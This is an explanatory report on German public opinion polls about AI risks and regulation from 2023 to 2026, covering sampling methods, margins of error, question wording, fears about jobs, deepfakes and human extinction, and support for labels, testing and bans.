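# German public opinion polls on AI risk and regulation, 2023 to 2025

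## The surveys and how they were made

Opinion polls on artificial intelligence (AI) became common in Germany in 2023. Pollsters asked people whether they saw AI as an opportunity or a danger, which harms they feared, and whether the state should regulate it. Regular sources of German polling include the ARD-DeutschlandTREND and the ZDF-Politbarometer, the political polls of the two national public broadcasters, and the institutes Allensbach, Forsa and Civey. Trade associations, companies, a party foundation and the federal government also commissioned surveys, often from the same institutes. These commissioned surveys supply most of the evidence for 2023 to 2025, because no AI question from either broadcaster's poll was found for those years.

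### The events behind the questions

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. *People's awareness and acceptance of ChatGPT in Germany* (2023), by the German internet research centre CAIS, called the speed of ChatGPT's spread striking, even compared with Instagram and TikTok. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. AI researchers and technology executives signed it. *Little trust in the state when it comes to AI regulation*, by the Bavarian research institute bidt, mentions the stir the letter caused.

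The European Union was already writing its AI Act. The Council, which represents the member states, presented its text on 6 December 2022. The European Parliament settled its position in June 2023 and final negotiations began straight afterwards, according to a parliamentary question from the Left party, which the federal government answered. The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. So people who called for AI laws in June 2023 did so while the Act was still a proposal, but by late 2025 it was already law.

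### The five series

Infratest dimap has run the ARD-DeutschlandTREND for the broadcaster ARD since 1997. It interviews only eligible voters, meaning German citizens aged 18 and over. The archive entry for Infratest dimap's *ARD-DeutschlandTrend 2023* (2025) lists 15,811 respondents for the year, or about 1,300 a month. The institute dials landline and mobile numbers in a 60 to 40 ratio and adds people drawn at random from an online access panel, a pool of people who have agreed to take surveys.

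The only AI questions found from this series are in Infratest dimap's *ARD-DeutschlandTREND April 2026* (2026), for which the institute interviewed 1,316 voters on 30 and 31 March 2026. Infratest dimap reported changes since earlier waves for several other questions in that report, including one on taxes that it compared with results from 2014 despite a slight difference in wording, but it reported none for the AI questions. That makes an earlier, similar AI question less likely, but it doesn't rule one out.

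Forschungsgruppe Wahlen, an institute in Mannheim, conducts the Politbarometer for the broadcaster ZDF. It has done so almost every month since 1977, according to the data archive GESIS (*Now available*, 2026), and the survey covers the voting-age population. The archived data file (Forschungsgruppe Wahlen, 2023) lists telephone interviews as the method, and a typical wave reaches somewhat more than 1,000 people. The questions in *Politbarometer Fragetexte September II 2025* (Forschungsgruppe Wahlen, 2025) deal with the budget, the AfD, social conflict, Gaza and Russian drones. None of them concerns AI either, though this is only one wave from a three-year period.

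Voters' priorities may be part of the explanation. In *Die deutsche Parteienlandschaft im Jahr 2023*, Angenendt and Poguntke tabulated the problems that Politbarometer respondents considered most important that year. Energy and climate averaged 36.7 percent, the coronavirus came last at 0.6 percent, and AI is not in the table. ZDF commissioned a survey on AI in 2024, *KI*, but its 1,000 respondents were all between 25 and 34, so they don't represent the whole electorate.

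The Institut für Demoskopie Allensbach polls regularly for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ) and publishes the tables behind each article, as it did for *Zukunftsfaktor Zuversicht* (Köcher, 2025), on public confidence. We found no such article on AI from 2023 to 2025, but *KI in aller Munde* (Lorch, 2026) presents Allensbach questions on AI from 2023 onwards, put to people aged 16 and over, usually in samples of around 1,000. For *Fast Food Wissen und virtuelle Liebe*, its study of AI assistants for Deutsche Telekom, Allensbach interviewed 1,040 people face to face in September 2024.

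Forsa, in Berlin, sells clients space in its multi-topic surveys. Its polls are harder to describe as a series because the method and the population surveyed vary with the order. For the Federal Press Office's *Current Questions on AI (June 2023)* (2024), Forsa telephoned 1,506 German speakers aged 14 and over. Samples of about 1,000 are more typical, such as the 1,004 adults telephoned for vzbv's *Einstellung zur Fahrzeugdatenverarbeitung* (2023), a survey on car data for the federation of consumer organisations. For Landesanstalt für Medien NRW's *Informationsverhalten Wahlen und Desinformation 2023* (2023), Forsa questioned 1,002 internet users online, which left out people who are offline.

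Civey, also in Berlin, polls people online, largely through questions on websites. Its clients choose which population it surveys. For *42 Per Cent of Germans Still Sceptical* (2023), a release from the internet industry association eco, Civey surveyed about 2,500 adult German citizens on one question and about 1,000 working adults on another.

| Series or institute | Dated AI questions found | Subject |
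|---|---|---|
| ARD-DeutschlandTREND | None for 2023 to 2025; 30–31 March 2026 | Effect on life over five years; three named risks |
| ZDF-Politbarometer | None | |
| Allensbach | 2023 | Whether AI will profoundly change society |
| Allensbach | 2024 and 2025 | Whether people have heard of AI |
| Allensbach for Telekom | 16–27 September 2024 | AI assistants |
| Forsa for the Federal Press Office | 26–28 June 2023 | Opportunity or risk; legal requirements |
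| Civey for eco | 7–8 November 2023 | Long-term benefit or damage; fear for one's own job |

Forsa has also polled on AI for the broadcasters RTL and ntv and for the TÜV association. The TÜV association's polls included questions on mandatory testing, which are relevant to regulation.

Several other bodies commissioned or ran AI surveys. The digital industry association Bitkom asked 1,007 people aged 16 and over a question about the opportunity and danger of AI for *Drei Viertel sehen Künstliche Intelligenz als Chance* (2023), published in February of that year. According to Bitkom's note on method, its in-house institute, Bitkom Research, interviews by telephone. In April 2023 the Centre for AI Risks & Impacts (KIRA) surveyed 2,500 adults on AI and its regulation. *Die digitale Spaltung der Gesellschaft* (2024), from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the foundation close to the Christian Democrats,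 is based on 1,522 telephone interviews from January 2024. *TechnikRadar 2025* (2025), part of a recurring survey of attitudes to technology, took AI as one of its main subjects.

### Random, quota and opt-in samples

In a random sample, people are selected by chance. A computer generates or picks telephone numbers at random, so everyone with a telephone has a known chance of being called, and the pollster can calculate a sampling error. In a quota sample, the method for which Allensbach is known in Germany, the institute tells each interviewer how many men and women, young and old people, workers and civil servants to find, and the interviewer chooses the individuals. The sample matches the population on these characteristics, but the interviewees are not chosen at random. In an opt-in sample, respondents choose themselves, for instance by clicking on a question beneath a news article.

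All these pollsters can then weight their data. If people over 50 are half the population but 60 percent of the sample, the pollster counts each of them as 0.83 of a person (50 divided by 60) and each younger respondent as 1.25 (50 divided by 40). The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung interviewed extra East Germans, then weighted them down to their real share of the population. Infratest dimap also weights by how people say they voted in the last election.

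Weighting reduces precision. In the example, the 1,000 weighted interviews are as precise as about 960 unweighted ones. That is a small loss, but more uneven weights cause a much larger one. Weighting also cannot correct for unrepresentative respondents within a group. If the pensioners in a sample are unusually keen on technology, counting each of them more heavily still overstates how keen pensioners are.

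Rival institutes, including Forsa, made their dispute with Civey public in 2018. They argued that people who click on a website poll select themselves, that any given citizen's chance of taking part is unknown, and that weighting does not make the results representative. Civey replied that it counts only users who have supplied details such as age, sex and postcode, then draws a sample from them and weights it. It also pointed out that telephone institutes fail to interview most of the people they call, so their respondents partly select themselves too.

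Civey's point about refusals is fair and applies to every telephone result here, but it doesn't make the two methods equivalent. Telephone pollsters start from randomly selected numbers, while Civey starts from visitors to particular websites. Infratest dimap's online respondents fall somewhere between, since they were randomly selected, but only from people who had already joined a panel.

This matters for polls on AI because people who stay away from the technology think differently about it. Lorch reports that 40 percent of non-users with an unclear picture of AI said it frightened them, against 8 percent of intensive users who keep themselves informed. An online sample with too few such non-users would, other things equal, make Germans seem less worried about AI than they are. Yet in Civey's November 2023 poll, 42 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in the long run and 28 percent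 expected a benefit. Missing non-users would not explain that pessimism, whatever other flaws the sample has.

### Margin of error

For a simple random sample, the usual 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of respondents. Take the ARD sample of 1,316 and a result of 50 percent. Then 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,316 is 0.00019, its square root is 0.0138, and 1.96 times that is 0.027, or 2.7 points either way. Infratest dimap rounds this to 3 points, and gives 2 points for a result of 10 percent.

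The margin of error is wider when comparing two polls, because chance affects both. With 1,000 respondents each and results near 50 percent, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or 4.4 points. A move from 48 to 51 percent between two such polls could therefore be due to chance. Margins for small subgroups are wider still. In a sample of 1,316, a party with 10 percent support has roughly 130 supporters, which gives a margin of 8.6 points.

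eco's release gives a statistical error of 3.3 points for its 2,500 respondents and 5.3 for its 1,000. The simple formula would give 2.0 and 3.1. Run backwards, and assuming the same 95 percent standard, the stated errors correspond to simple random samples of only about 880 and 340 people. Heavy weighting would produce a loss of that size. The gap between 42 and 28 percent would still be too large for chance at 880 respondents, where the margin for such a gap is about 5.5 points. But for an opt-in sample any such figure rests on the assumption that weighting has removed the differences between those who clicked and everyone else. No margin of error, for any kind of sample, covers refusals or a slanted question.

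### Three kinds of question

In an overall-judgement question, respondents give a single verdict on AI. German pollsters usually ask whether AI is an opportunity or a danger, but Infratest dimap asked whether it would improve or worsen life over the next five years. These questions differ slightly, since a person can see an opportunity for German industry and still expect their own life to get worse.

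In a question about a named harm, the pollster names a specific danger, such as job losses or deepfakes (realistic but fake images or videos of real people), and asks how serious it is. People may not have thought of the danger themselves, so high figures show that they recognise it when a pollster mentions it, but not necessarily that it worries them day to day. It also matters whose harm the question is about. On job losses, eco asked only working people, and only about their own jobs, while Infratest dimap asked all voters about job losses as a risk of AI.

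A policy demand is a view about what the state or companies should do. In its survey for the Federal Press Office, Forsa asked people whether they wanted legal requirements for AI. People can want such rules without disliking the technology.

A person's answers to different kinds of question can look opposed without being inconsistent. At the end of March 2026, 38 percent of voters told Infratest dimap that AI would improve life and 91 percent rated deepfakes and similar images a large or very large risk, so at least 29 percent must have said both. Some of Allensbach's questions fit none of the three kinds, such as whether people expect AI to transform society profoundly, because the answer doesn't show whether they think that would be good.

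### What a client can influence

Clients influence a survey first through the choice of subject. In Deutsche Telekom's *AI can expand our cognitive abilities*, Allensbach's researcher on the AI assistants study said that the topic suited a company that stands for digital communication. This is not improper, but it means people were largely answering questions that somebody had a reason to pay for. The TÜV association represents companies that would gain work from compulsory AI testing, and Bitkom's members sell digital products. The federal government had a stake in Forsa's survey of late June 2023, because the final negotiations on the AI Act had just begun and Germany took part in them through the Council.

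The answer options can also affect the results. Bitkom reported degrees of opportunity and danger, and 73 percent saw AI as some degree of opportunity. When Allensbach asked in 2026 whether people associated AI more with opportunities or with risks, it also counted "both" as an answer, and 61 percent gave it. The polls were three years apart and worded differently, so the middle category can't account for the whole difference, but it could easily account for much of it. A pollster can leave out that category without intending to mislead.

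Clients can also influence the published result by combining answer categories after the survey. The *KI-Chancenmonitor* (FDP-Fraktion, 2024), from the parliamentary group of the liberal FDP, then a party in government, reported that 75 percent of the population saw "at least" a balance of opportunities and risks. That total combines people who saw more opportunities with those who thought the two were equal. An opponent of AI could have added the second group to those who saw more risks and published a different number from the same data.

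Clients sometimes publish results they don't welcome. eco's headline figure of 42 percent was bad news for the internet industry, and eco qualified it with the word "still" and added a statement from its chair, Oliver Süme, that politics "must not be driven by fear and scepticism". That advice is eco's opinion rather than a survey finding, and someone else could have used the same figure to argue for stricter rules. The Federal Press Office went further and deposited its June 2023 data, with all 71 variables, at GESIS, where other researchers can check the results.

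## Whether Germans saw AI as an opportunity or a danger, and what they feared

Bitkom's figures go back to 2017, when 48 percent of respondents saw AI mainly as an opportunity, according to its *Die Menschen wollen KI* (2020). The share rose to 62 percent in 2018, 68 percent in 2020 and 73 percent in February 2023, when 24 percent saw AI as a danger. Of the 25-point rise, 20 points came by 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

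Some of that early rise may just reflect more people having heard of AI. In 2017, 22 percent told Bitkom that they had never heard or read about it, and by 2020 only 5 percent said so. If none of these people called AI an opportunity, the share who did among everyone else rose from 62 percent (48/78) to 72 percent (68/95), or 10 points instead of 20. Achim Berg, then Bitkom's president, concluded that better-informed people see the opportunities of AI. The figures are consistent with that, but they compare whole populations in different years, so they can't show that learning about AI changed anyone's mind.

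In February 2023, Bitkom reported that 47 percent of respondents saw AI more as an opportunity and 14 percent more as a danger, which puts 61 percent in the two moderate categories. Another 26 percent saw it only as an opportunity, and 10 percent only as a danger.

Three years later the picture was similar. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) is based on telephone interviews with 1,003 people between mid-February and mid-March 2026. 69 percent saw AI as an opportunity, five points fewer than in the previous survey, and 27 percent saw it as a danger, four points more. Chance alone usually produces changes of up to about four points between two samples of this size, so the five-point fall is only just large enough to suggest a real change. Answers about specific worries in the same survey don't suggest that people became more fearful. The share with no worries about AI rose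 from 5 percent in 2025 to 11 percent, and the share afraid of being manipulated by AI fell from 34 to 27 percent.

### Less favourable results from other pollsters

Other pollsters used different questions and found far less enthusiasm.

| Date | Survey | Question | Positive | Negative | Middle or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Bitkom | More an opportunity or more a danger? | 73 | 24 | 3 |
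| April 2023 | KIRA, reported by bidt | For or against the development of AI? | 29 | 38 | 33 |
| November 2023 | Civey for eco | Long-term benefit or damage to humanity? | 28 | 42 | 30 |
| January 2024 | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung | "AI will make many things better" | 29 | 31 | 40 |
| February–March 2026 | Bitkom | More an opportunity or more a danger? | 69 | 27 | 4 |
| March 2026 | Infratest dimap for ARD | Will AI improve or worsen our life over five years? | 38 | 45 | 17 |

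In each of the three surveys between April 2023 and January 2024, at least 30 percent of respondents took no side. Many of them would presumably have picked one of Bitkom's two answers if Bitkom had surveyed them.

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's respondents were neither very optimistic nor very pessimistic about AI. Only 29 percent agreed that it would make many things better, but only 25 percent agreed that it creates more problems than it solves, while 36 percent disagreed. Developments in AI frightened 28 percent. KIRA's respondents were more pessimistic about the next ten years, with 22.1 percent expecting AI to have a very negative effect on the world and fewer than 3 percent a very positive one, though 38.5 percent expected both good and bad effects.

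For TechnikRadar 2025, Forsa asked 2,003 people online to rate both the benefit and the risk of AI from 0 to 10 instead of choosing between them. In its summary of the survey, *Was die Deutschen über Technik denken* (2025), the German academy of engineering sciences (acatech) reports that both ratings were consistently above 5. People were more favourable about AI that analyses medical images. They rated the benefit and risk of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, about equally.

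### Why Bitkom and ARD disagreed in 2026

The two 2026 polls in the table are useful to compare because both institutes are experienced and asked at almost the same time. Their positive results were 69 and 38 percent, a far larger gap than chance would produce.

The polls' different dates explain little of the gap between their results. Bitkom's interviewers finished about two weeks before Infratest dimap started. German media were then covering a television presenter's allegation that her former partner had spread pornographic deepfakes of her, and his lawyer had announced legal action over the first report. The case may have made some people more pessimistic about AI, but it is unlikely to have changed the views of a third of the country in two weeks.

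The samples differ in three ways, and none of the differences is big enough.

- **Age.** Bitkom includes 16- and 17-year-olds, who are probably keener on AI. But among Bitkom's least favourable age group, people of 65 and over, 58 percent still saw an opportunity. In the ARD poll's youngest group, aged 18 to 34, 51 percent expected an improvement and 37 percent the opposite, as The Star's *Survey shows Germans divided over AI's impact on future* reports from the news agency dpa. No change in the age mix could close a gap like that.
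- **Citizenship.** The ARD poll leaves out residents without a German passport. Even if a fifth of Bitkom's population fell outside ARD's, and every one of them expected an improvement, ARD's 38 percent would rise only to about 50.
- **Telephone and online interviews.** Bitkom only telephones, while Infratest dimap conducted 785 interviews by telephone and 531 online. If ARD's telephone respondents had been as positive as Bitkom's, they alone would have brought the unweighted total to 41 percent, without a single positive answer online.

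Bitkom's commercial interest is a reason for suspicion, but its question is balanced, and it published unflattering results from the same interviews, including that 42 percent would rather live in a world without AI. The other survey questions could have affected the answers more. Infratest dimap's poll also covered taxes, welfare cuts and the government, with which 84 percent were dissatisfied. If those questions came first, they may have made people more pessimistic about the future in general.

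ARD's five-year horizon is a weaker explanation than it looks. In Bitkom's poll, 76 percent of respondents thought AI was already changing society noticeably or would do so within five years, so most of them were probably thinking of roughly the same period. Asking about the long term, as eco did, did not make people more optimistic.

The remaining explanation is the wording, which probably accounts for most of the gap, and there is direct evidence for it. In January 2024 the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung asked the same people several questions about AI. Of these people, 66 percent saw advantages for innovation in Germany, 61 percent for the economy and 51 percent for themselves, but only 29 percent agreed that AI would make many things better. The results differ by 37 points even though the sample, client, method and date were the same. Part of the difference comes from the "partly" option, which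 only the last of these questions offered. The rest comes from what people were judging, since they can call AI an opportunity if they think something good could come of it, but to say that it will improve our life they must also expect companies, politicians and other people to use it well.

Polls can measure a trend only if the question, population and method stay the same. The rise in Bitkom's series from 2017 to 2020 meets that test, with the caveat about people who had never heard of AI, and the small fall in early 2026 only just meets it. The ARD question has a single result so far. There is no evidence that confidence collapsed between February and November 2023, although comparing Bitkom's 73 percent with eco's 28 percent would suggest it.

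### Age, party and use

Younger people were more favourable towards AI in most of these surveys. In Bitkom's 2026 survey, 81 percent of those under 30 saw AI as an opportunity, 23 points more than among those 65 and over. In eco's 2023 poll, more people under 40 expected a benefit than expected damage, with 38 percent of 18- to 29-year-olds and 41.3 percent of those in their thirties expecting a benefit. KIRA, however, found no significant differences by age or party in April 2023.

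By March 2026 supporters of different parties did disagree, though not along a simple line from left to right.

| Party supporters | Improve life | Worsen life |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 52 | 37 |
| CDU/CSU | 48 | 42 |
| SPD | 38 | 46 |
| AfD | 34 | 49 |
| The Left | 29 | 55 |

These Infratest dimap figures come from small groups, with perhaps 130 people in the Left's. The gaps for the CDU/CSU and the SPD are small enough to be chance, but the pessimism among supporters of the Left and the AfD is too large to be. These two groups were also the least satisfied with the federal government, at 5 percent for the Left and 3 percent for the AfD. General distrust may explain part of their answers on AI, but only 14 percent of Greens supporters were satisfied with the government, and they were the most optimistic about AI.

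The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung found that 63 percent of people with the Abitur (the school-leaving certificate for university entrance) or a degree expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 35 percent of those with the lowest school certificate.

The split between users and non-users is about as wide. In Bitkom's 2026 survey, 58 percent of non-users would rather live in a world without AI, compared with 32 percent of users, and 59 percent of non-users felt left behind by it, compared with 26 percent of users. People who dislike a technology tend not to use it, and 44 percent of non-users gave lack of trust as a reason for not using AI, so these gaps don't show that using AI makes people like it. Age also complicates the comparison, since 78 percent of people aged 30 to 49 used AI but only 30 percent of those over 64 did.

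### Jobs

Germans were much more worried about jobs in general than about their own. In Civey's November 2023 poll for eco, 12.1 percent of working people feared losing their job because of AI and 79.6 percent did not. Fear was above average among 18- to 29-year-olds, although they were also more hopeful about AI. The chair of eco suggested that young people expect more from AI, both good and bad, which is plausible but untested.

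In a Bitkom survey of 550 working people in early 2026, 23 percent thought an AI could largely replace them in their occupation, and 22 percent named the possible loss of their job as a disadvantage of AI at their workplace. Far more named unclear responsibility for mistakes (62 percent), uncertainty about where data goes (59 percent) and less human contact (55 percent). The difference between Civey's 12 percent and Bitkom's 22 percent does not show that fear nearly doubled, because Civey asked people whether they feared for their job, while Bitkom let them pick from a list of drawbacks. Perhaps more telling, 22 percent said their own company had already cut jobs or left them unfilled because of AI, though employees may not know the real reason for a cut.

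In the April 2026 ARD poll, 64 percent of voters saw a large or very large risk of job losses in the economy as a whole, though only 17 percent called it very large. Another 29 percent thought the risk fairly small and 4 percent saw none. In TechnikRadar 2025, a lower share, 43 percent, agreed that the growing use of AI threatens jobs in Germany, while 21 percent disagreed and 37 percent were undecided. TechnikRadar's middle option probably explains much of the difference. The fear predates ChatGPT. In 2020, 65 percent told Bitkom they feared AI would lead to job losses.

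The personal and general answers are less contradictory than they seem. If AI put one worker in ten out of a job, the German economy would suffer a severe shock, but nine in ten workers would have been right not to fear for their own positions. Some people may also underestimate their personal risk, but we can't tell from the polls how many.

### Fakes and democracy

Forsa surveyed Germans for the TÜV association (TÜV-Verband) in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Aussiedlerbote's *One year of ChatGPT* gives this date in its report on a follow-up survey, which Forsa conducted that autumn with 1,008 people aged 16 and over. In the spring survey, respondents said how far they agreed with statements about generative AI, systems that produce text, images or video. The published percentages combine "totally agree" and "mostly agree".

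In TÜV-Verband's *Do you agree with the following statements about the effect* (2023), 91 percent agreed that it is hardly possible to tell whether images and videos are real or generated, and 51 percent considered the technology a danger to democracy. At least 40 percent therefore agreed with the first statement but not the second. In a companion question, *Do you agree with the following statements about possible chances and risks* (2023), 82 percent thought society unprepared for such technology and 76 percent thought it left personal data unprotected. These figures are probably somewhat high, because some people agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out.

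In the ARD poll three years later, 90 percent of voters saw a large or very large risk that people would struggle to tell true news from false, and 91 percent saw such a risk from deepfakes. According to The Star, 53 percent called the deepfake risk very large and 47 percent said the same of the news risk, roughly three times the share who said this about jobs.

Bitkom's poll from the same month found a much lower share, with 50 percent worried about false information that is hard to recognise. Bitkom asked people to pick their worries from a list, whereas Infratest dimap asked them to rate each risk. So about nine in ten Germans accept that AI fakes are a serious risk, but only about half count them among their own worries.

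The most recent result on democracy is from Forsa's September 2026 poll for the broadcasters RTL and ntv. *Umfrage* (2026), a report on FinanzNachrichten, states that a large majority saw the possible misuse of AI as a danger to democracy. The increase from 51 percent in 2023 may reflect growing alarm, but the 2026 poll was about misuse, and it is easier to agree that misuse of a technology is dangerous than that the technology itself is.

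### Human extinction

On 10 November 2026 the trade association Bitkom published *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), based on a Bitkom Research survey of 1,006 people aged 16 and over. Of those surveyed, 49 percent feared that an AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity, as IT Finanzmagazin's *Not-Aus-Schalter für alle KI-Systeme?* (2026) reports, and 80 percent saw AI in the wrong hands as a danger to humanity. Yet 56 percent thought AI was more an opportunity than a risk for humanity.

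| | All | 16 to 29 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear that AI could wipe out humanity | 49 | 34 | 61 |
| More an opportunity than a risk for humanity | 56 | 66 | 49 |
| Confident about AI that plans, decides and acts by itself | 47 | 58 | 34 |

The contradiction here is easy to overstate. The two shares, 49 and 56 percent, add up to 105 percent, so at least 5 percent of respondents must have given both answers. Among people under 30, the shares add up to exactly 100 percent, so it is possible that nobody in that group held both views. The real overlap is probably larger than these minimums. Across all respondents, it would be 27 percent (0.49 × 0.56) if the two answers were unrelated, but it is likely lower because fearful people are presumably less likely to see an opportunity.

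Those who did give both answers may have held consistent views. The extinction item is about what AI *could* do, and someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent can reasonably fear it and still expect AI to turn out well. Also, one item is about AI that acts on its own, while the other is about AI in general, which includes translation software and tools for reading X-rays. The answers don't show how people weighed a small chance of extinction against likely benefits.

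The 56 percent is not directly comparable with the 69 percent of early spring, because Bitkom had added "for humanity", replaced "danger" with "risk", and asked the question in a survey about AI safety. Opinion may well have worsened in between, since there were many warnings about AI that autumn. In September a researcher resigned from the American AI company Anthropic and said that its developers believed the technology could destroy humanity, according to *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), a report by the Protestant news agency epd. *Not-Aus für KI*, published by manage it, quotes Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, blaming both "theoretical alarmism" and numerous security incidents for the loss of trust. Separating the effect of these events from the effect of the wording would require repeating the spring question.

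Fear that AI could threaten humanity was already common in Germany in spring 2023. In April, weeks after the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, KIRA asked people which possible effects of AI worried them most. bidt reports that 58.4 percent named a super-AI that could threaten humanity, slightly more than named AI's influence on public debate (56.7 percent) or widespread surveillance (54.0 percent). That is higher than Bitkom's 49 percent three and a half years later, but a threat to humanity is a broader idea than extinction, and people can find a prospect extremely worrying without believing in it.

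Germans held milder versions of the fear even earlier. In 2020, 46 percent told Bitkom they feared machines would take away people's power to decide for themselves. By February 2023 this had fallen to 35 percent, a drop well beyond the margin of error. In TechnikRadar 2025, 39 percent agreed that humans are losing importance as AI displaces them. Agreement was higher among people over 65 (54 percent) than among those aged 16 to 34 (23 percent), an age pattern similar to the one Bitkom found on extinction.

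## What Germans wanted from regulation

Headlines saying that Germans want AI regulated combine several demands. Pollsters asked whether there should be any rules, whether rules should be stricter, whether the state should require something specific such as labels or tests, and whether developers should pause. Support ranged from 38 to 92 percent, depending on the demand. Pollsters also asked whether people trust the state to regulate AI well, which measures opinion of the government more than of AI.

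### Stricter rules

Many Germans wanted more AI regulation before ChatGPT existed. In November 2019, bidt surveyed 1,000 adult internet users through Google Surveys, which made website visitors answer questions before they could read a page. Stürz, Stumpf and Mendel (2020) report in *Künstliche Intelligenz verstehen und gestalten* that 48 percent agreed that AI needs more state control and regulation to prevent unwanted effects, while 14 percent disagreed, 15 percent were neutral and 23 percent had no opinion. In the same survey, 53 percent thought Germany risked falling behind other countries in AI.

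Without the neutral and undecided respondents, the share wanting more control would have been 77 percent (48 of 62). Agreement rose with age, from 40 percent of those under 35 to 57 percent of those over 54.

In July and August 2023, bidt surveyed 3,020 internet users aged 16 and over about generative AI. According to bidt's *Generative AI*, 52 percent agreed that the use of this technology should be more strongly regulated. The 2019 survey had a different subject and sample, so the four-point difference between the results means little, but it doesn't suggest that demand for regulation surged after ChatGPT's release.

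bidt also divided respondents by whether they used generative AI and whether they knew that it can produce false statements.

| | Want stronger regulation | Want providers to have to name sources |
|---|---|---|
| Users who knew about errors | 55 | 69 |
| Non-users who knew about errors | about 67 | 84 |
| Users who did not know | 39 | 39 |
| Non-users who did not know | 47 | 56 |

bidt concludes that knowledge of AI's weaknesses drives the wish for regulation more than vague fear does. Age is unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups of users, whose average ages were 36 and 32. But people who know about AI's errors may also differ in education or in their interest in politics, so the survey can't show that learning about errors makes people want rules.

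The newspaper Tagesspiegel reported in April 2023 that a majority wanted stricter rules for AI development. The pollster and the exact percentage remain unidentified, so this result adds little to bidt's.

### Any rules at all

Support was much higher when pollsters did not ask about *more* regulation. In the TÜV association's spring 2023 survey, 91 percent agreed that lawmakers should create a legal framework for the safe use of AI, according to Statista's *Opinions on the legal framework of the use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023). That statement is hard to disagree with, since few people would argue for unsafe use, and someone who wanted only very light rules could agree too.

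In the same survey, 83 percent agreed that AI rules in the EU should reflect European values. The TÜV association's press release *Große Mehrheit fordert gesetzliche Vorgaben für sichere KI* opens with the same figure, but as the share of citizens who favour regulating AI. The fieldwork date and the question asked are unclear. In the release, the association called for quick adoption of the AI Act, so it must predate the Act's final approval in May 2024, and the figure could come from the spring survey or the follow-up that autumn. If it comes from the spring survey, the association presented a view about which values EU rules should reflect as support for regulation itself. The 91 percent figure is safer to cite because its wording is known.

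### Labels, tests and bans

Germans strongly supported specific rules that would inform them or make AI safer, and usually supported bans less. In a Bitkom survey from Achim Berg's time as president, which ended in 2023, 85 percent wanted AI systems in Germany to be tested especially thoroughly and used in devices only after approval, while 44 percent wanted to ban certain applications. Berg concluded that people want control and safety instead of bans, but the two figures mean that at least 29 percent wanted testing and approval as well as bans.

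The clearest comparison comes from *Innovation versus Kontrolle* (2025), a study of AI in political campaigns. In May 2024, before that year's European election, Fecher, Jost and colleagues asked 1,991 people aged 18 to 69 from an online panel, "How useful do you find the following proposals?"

| Proposal for political communication | Support |
|---|---|
| Label AI images that show realistic people or events | 84 |
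| Label all AI-generated political content | 83 |
| Label content that is obviously artificial | 79 |
| Parties voluntarily give up using AI | 48 |
| Ban the use of AI completely | 38 |

Thirty-two percent rejected a complete ban. The same people answered every item, so the 46-point gap between labels and a ban can't be due to differences between samples. But people can find a proposal useful without demanding a law. Labels are also easy to support because they leave parties free to use AI and require nothing of voters.

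Seeing greater risks in political AI was the strongest predictor of support for labels and for bans. People with more education, more knowledge of AI or more curiosity about technology tended to support labels but oppose bans. This fits bidt's finding that informed people are more favourable to regulation, but suggests they prefer milder forms of it.

Germans did not reject every ban, though. *Umfrage zur Bewertung von Chancen und Risiken beim Einsatz von KI* (Kettner and Thorun, 2024) reports a YouGov online survey of 1,022 adults from October 2024. YouGov ran the survey for the CDR-Initiative, which promotes companies' responsible use of digital technology, and the federal consumer protection ministry commissioned the published fact sheet. Respondents rated the importance of five demands on politicians.

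| Demand | Very important | Rather important | Unimportant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear liability for damage and wrong decisions | 64 | 23 | 8 |
| One place where people can easily complain about violations | 54 | 31 | 10 |
| Watch the technology and make further rules if needed | 55 | 30 | 9 |
| Enforce existing rules uniformly across Europe | 51 | 30 | 12 |
| Ban companies from using facial recognition in public | 46 | 28 | 17 |

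The facial recognition ban was the least popular of the five, but 74 percent called it important. The question gave supermarkets as an example, so people could picture being watched while shopping and might not have thought of anything they would lose from a ban. A ban on all AI in campaigns is broader because it would also cover harmless uses such as correcting a speech.

The 85 percent who wanted further rules were answering a question that included the words "if needed", so someone who thought existing rules were enough for now could agree. Most people rated nearly everything on the survey's lists important. For example, 87 percent thought it important that companies label AI content, and 80 percent that they consider environmental effects. The share who answered "very important" is therefore a better guide to priorities, and liability clearly ranks first by that measure.

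### Trust in the state

KIRA's April 2023 survey is the main German source on whether people trust the state to regulate AI. bidt reports that 72.4 percent had little or no trust in the state to regulate AI adequately and control its risks, 6.3 percent had some or great trust, and the remaining 21 percent or so were in the middle or had no opinion. Views on developing AI were much less one-sided, with 17.6 percent clearly against it and 9.6 percent clearly in favour.

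KIRA found concern about AI across parties and age groups. However, a party with 10 percent support would have had only about 250 supporters in the sample, so the survey could have missed moderate differences between parties. bidt does not break down trust in the state by party.

KIRA's result is compatible with the TÜV association's survey from the same month, in which 91 percent supported a legal framework. If both surveys described the same population accurately, at least 63 percent of Germans wanted a legal framework while having little or no trust in the state to regulate AI well. Someone can think that ministries are slow and know too little about AI, and still prefer imperfect rules to leaving the decisions to companies. They may also want the EU or independent testers to do part of the work.

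Outside AI, vzbv's *Chartbericht Verbraucherreport 2024* found the same combination: 84 percent said politicians bore a strong responsibility for protecting consumers, but trust in them to do so was low.

Fecher and colleagues found that people who doubted that the political system responds to citizens were more likely to support both labels and bans. This may not apply to AI rules in general, because the rules in their study would restrict politicians, and people who distrust politicians have an obvious reason to want that. Still, it shows that distrust of politics doesn't have to reduce support for regulation.

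KIRA's question doesn't show what people distrusted. Some may have expected rules that were too weak, others rules that were too strict or that nobody would enforce. Distrust may well have continued, since BigData-Insider's *TÜV-Verband e.V*, a list of the association's articles, includes a December 2024 headline about consumers having little trust in AI policy. The headline gives no figures, so it doesn't show whether trust had risen or fallen since KIRA's survey.

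### Did competitiveness change the answer?

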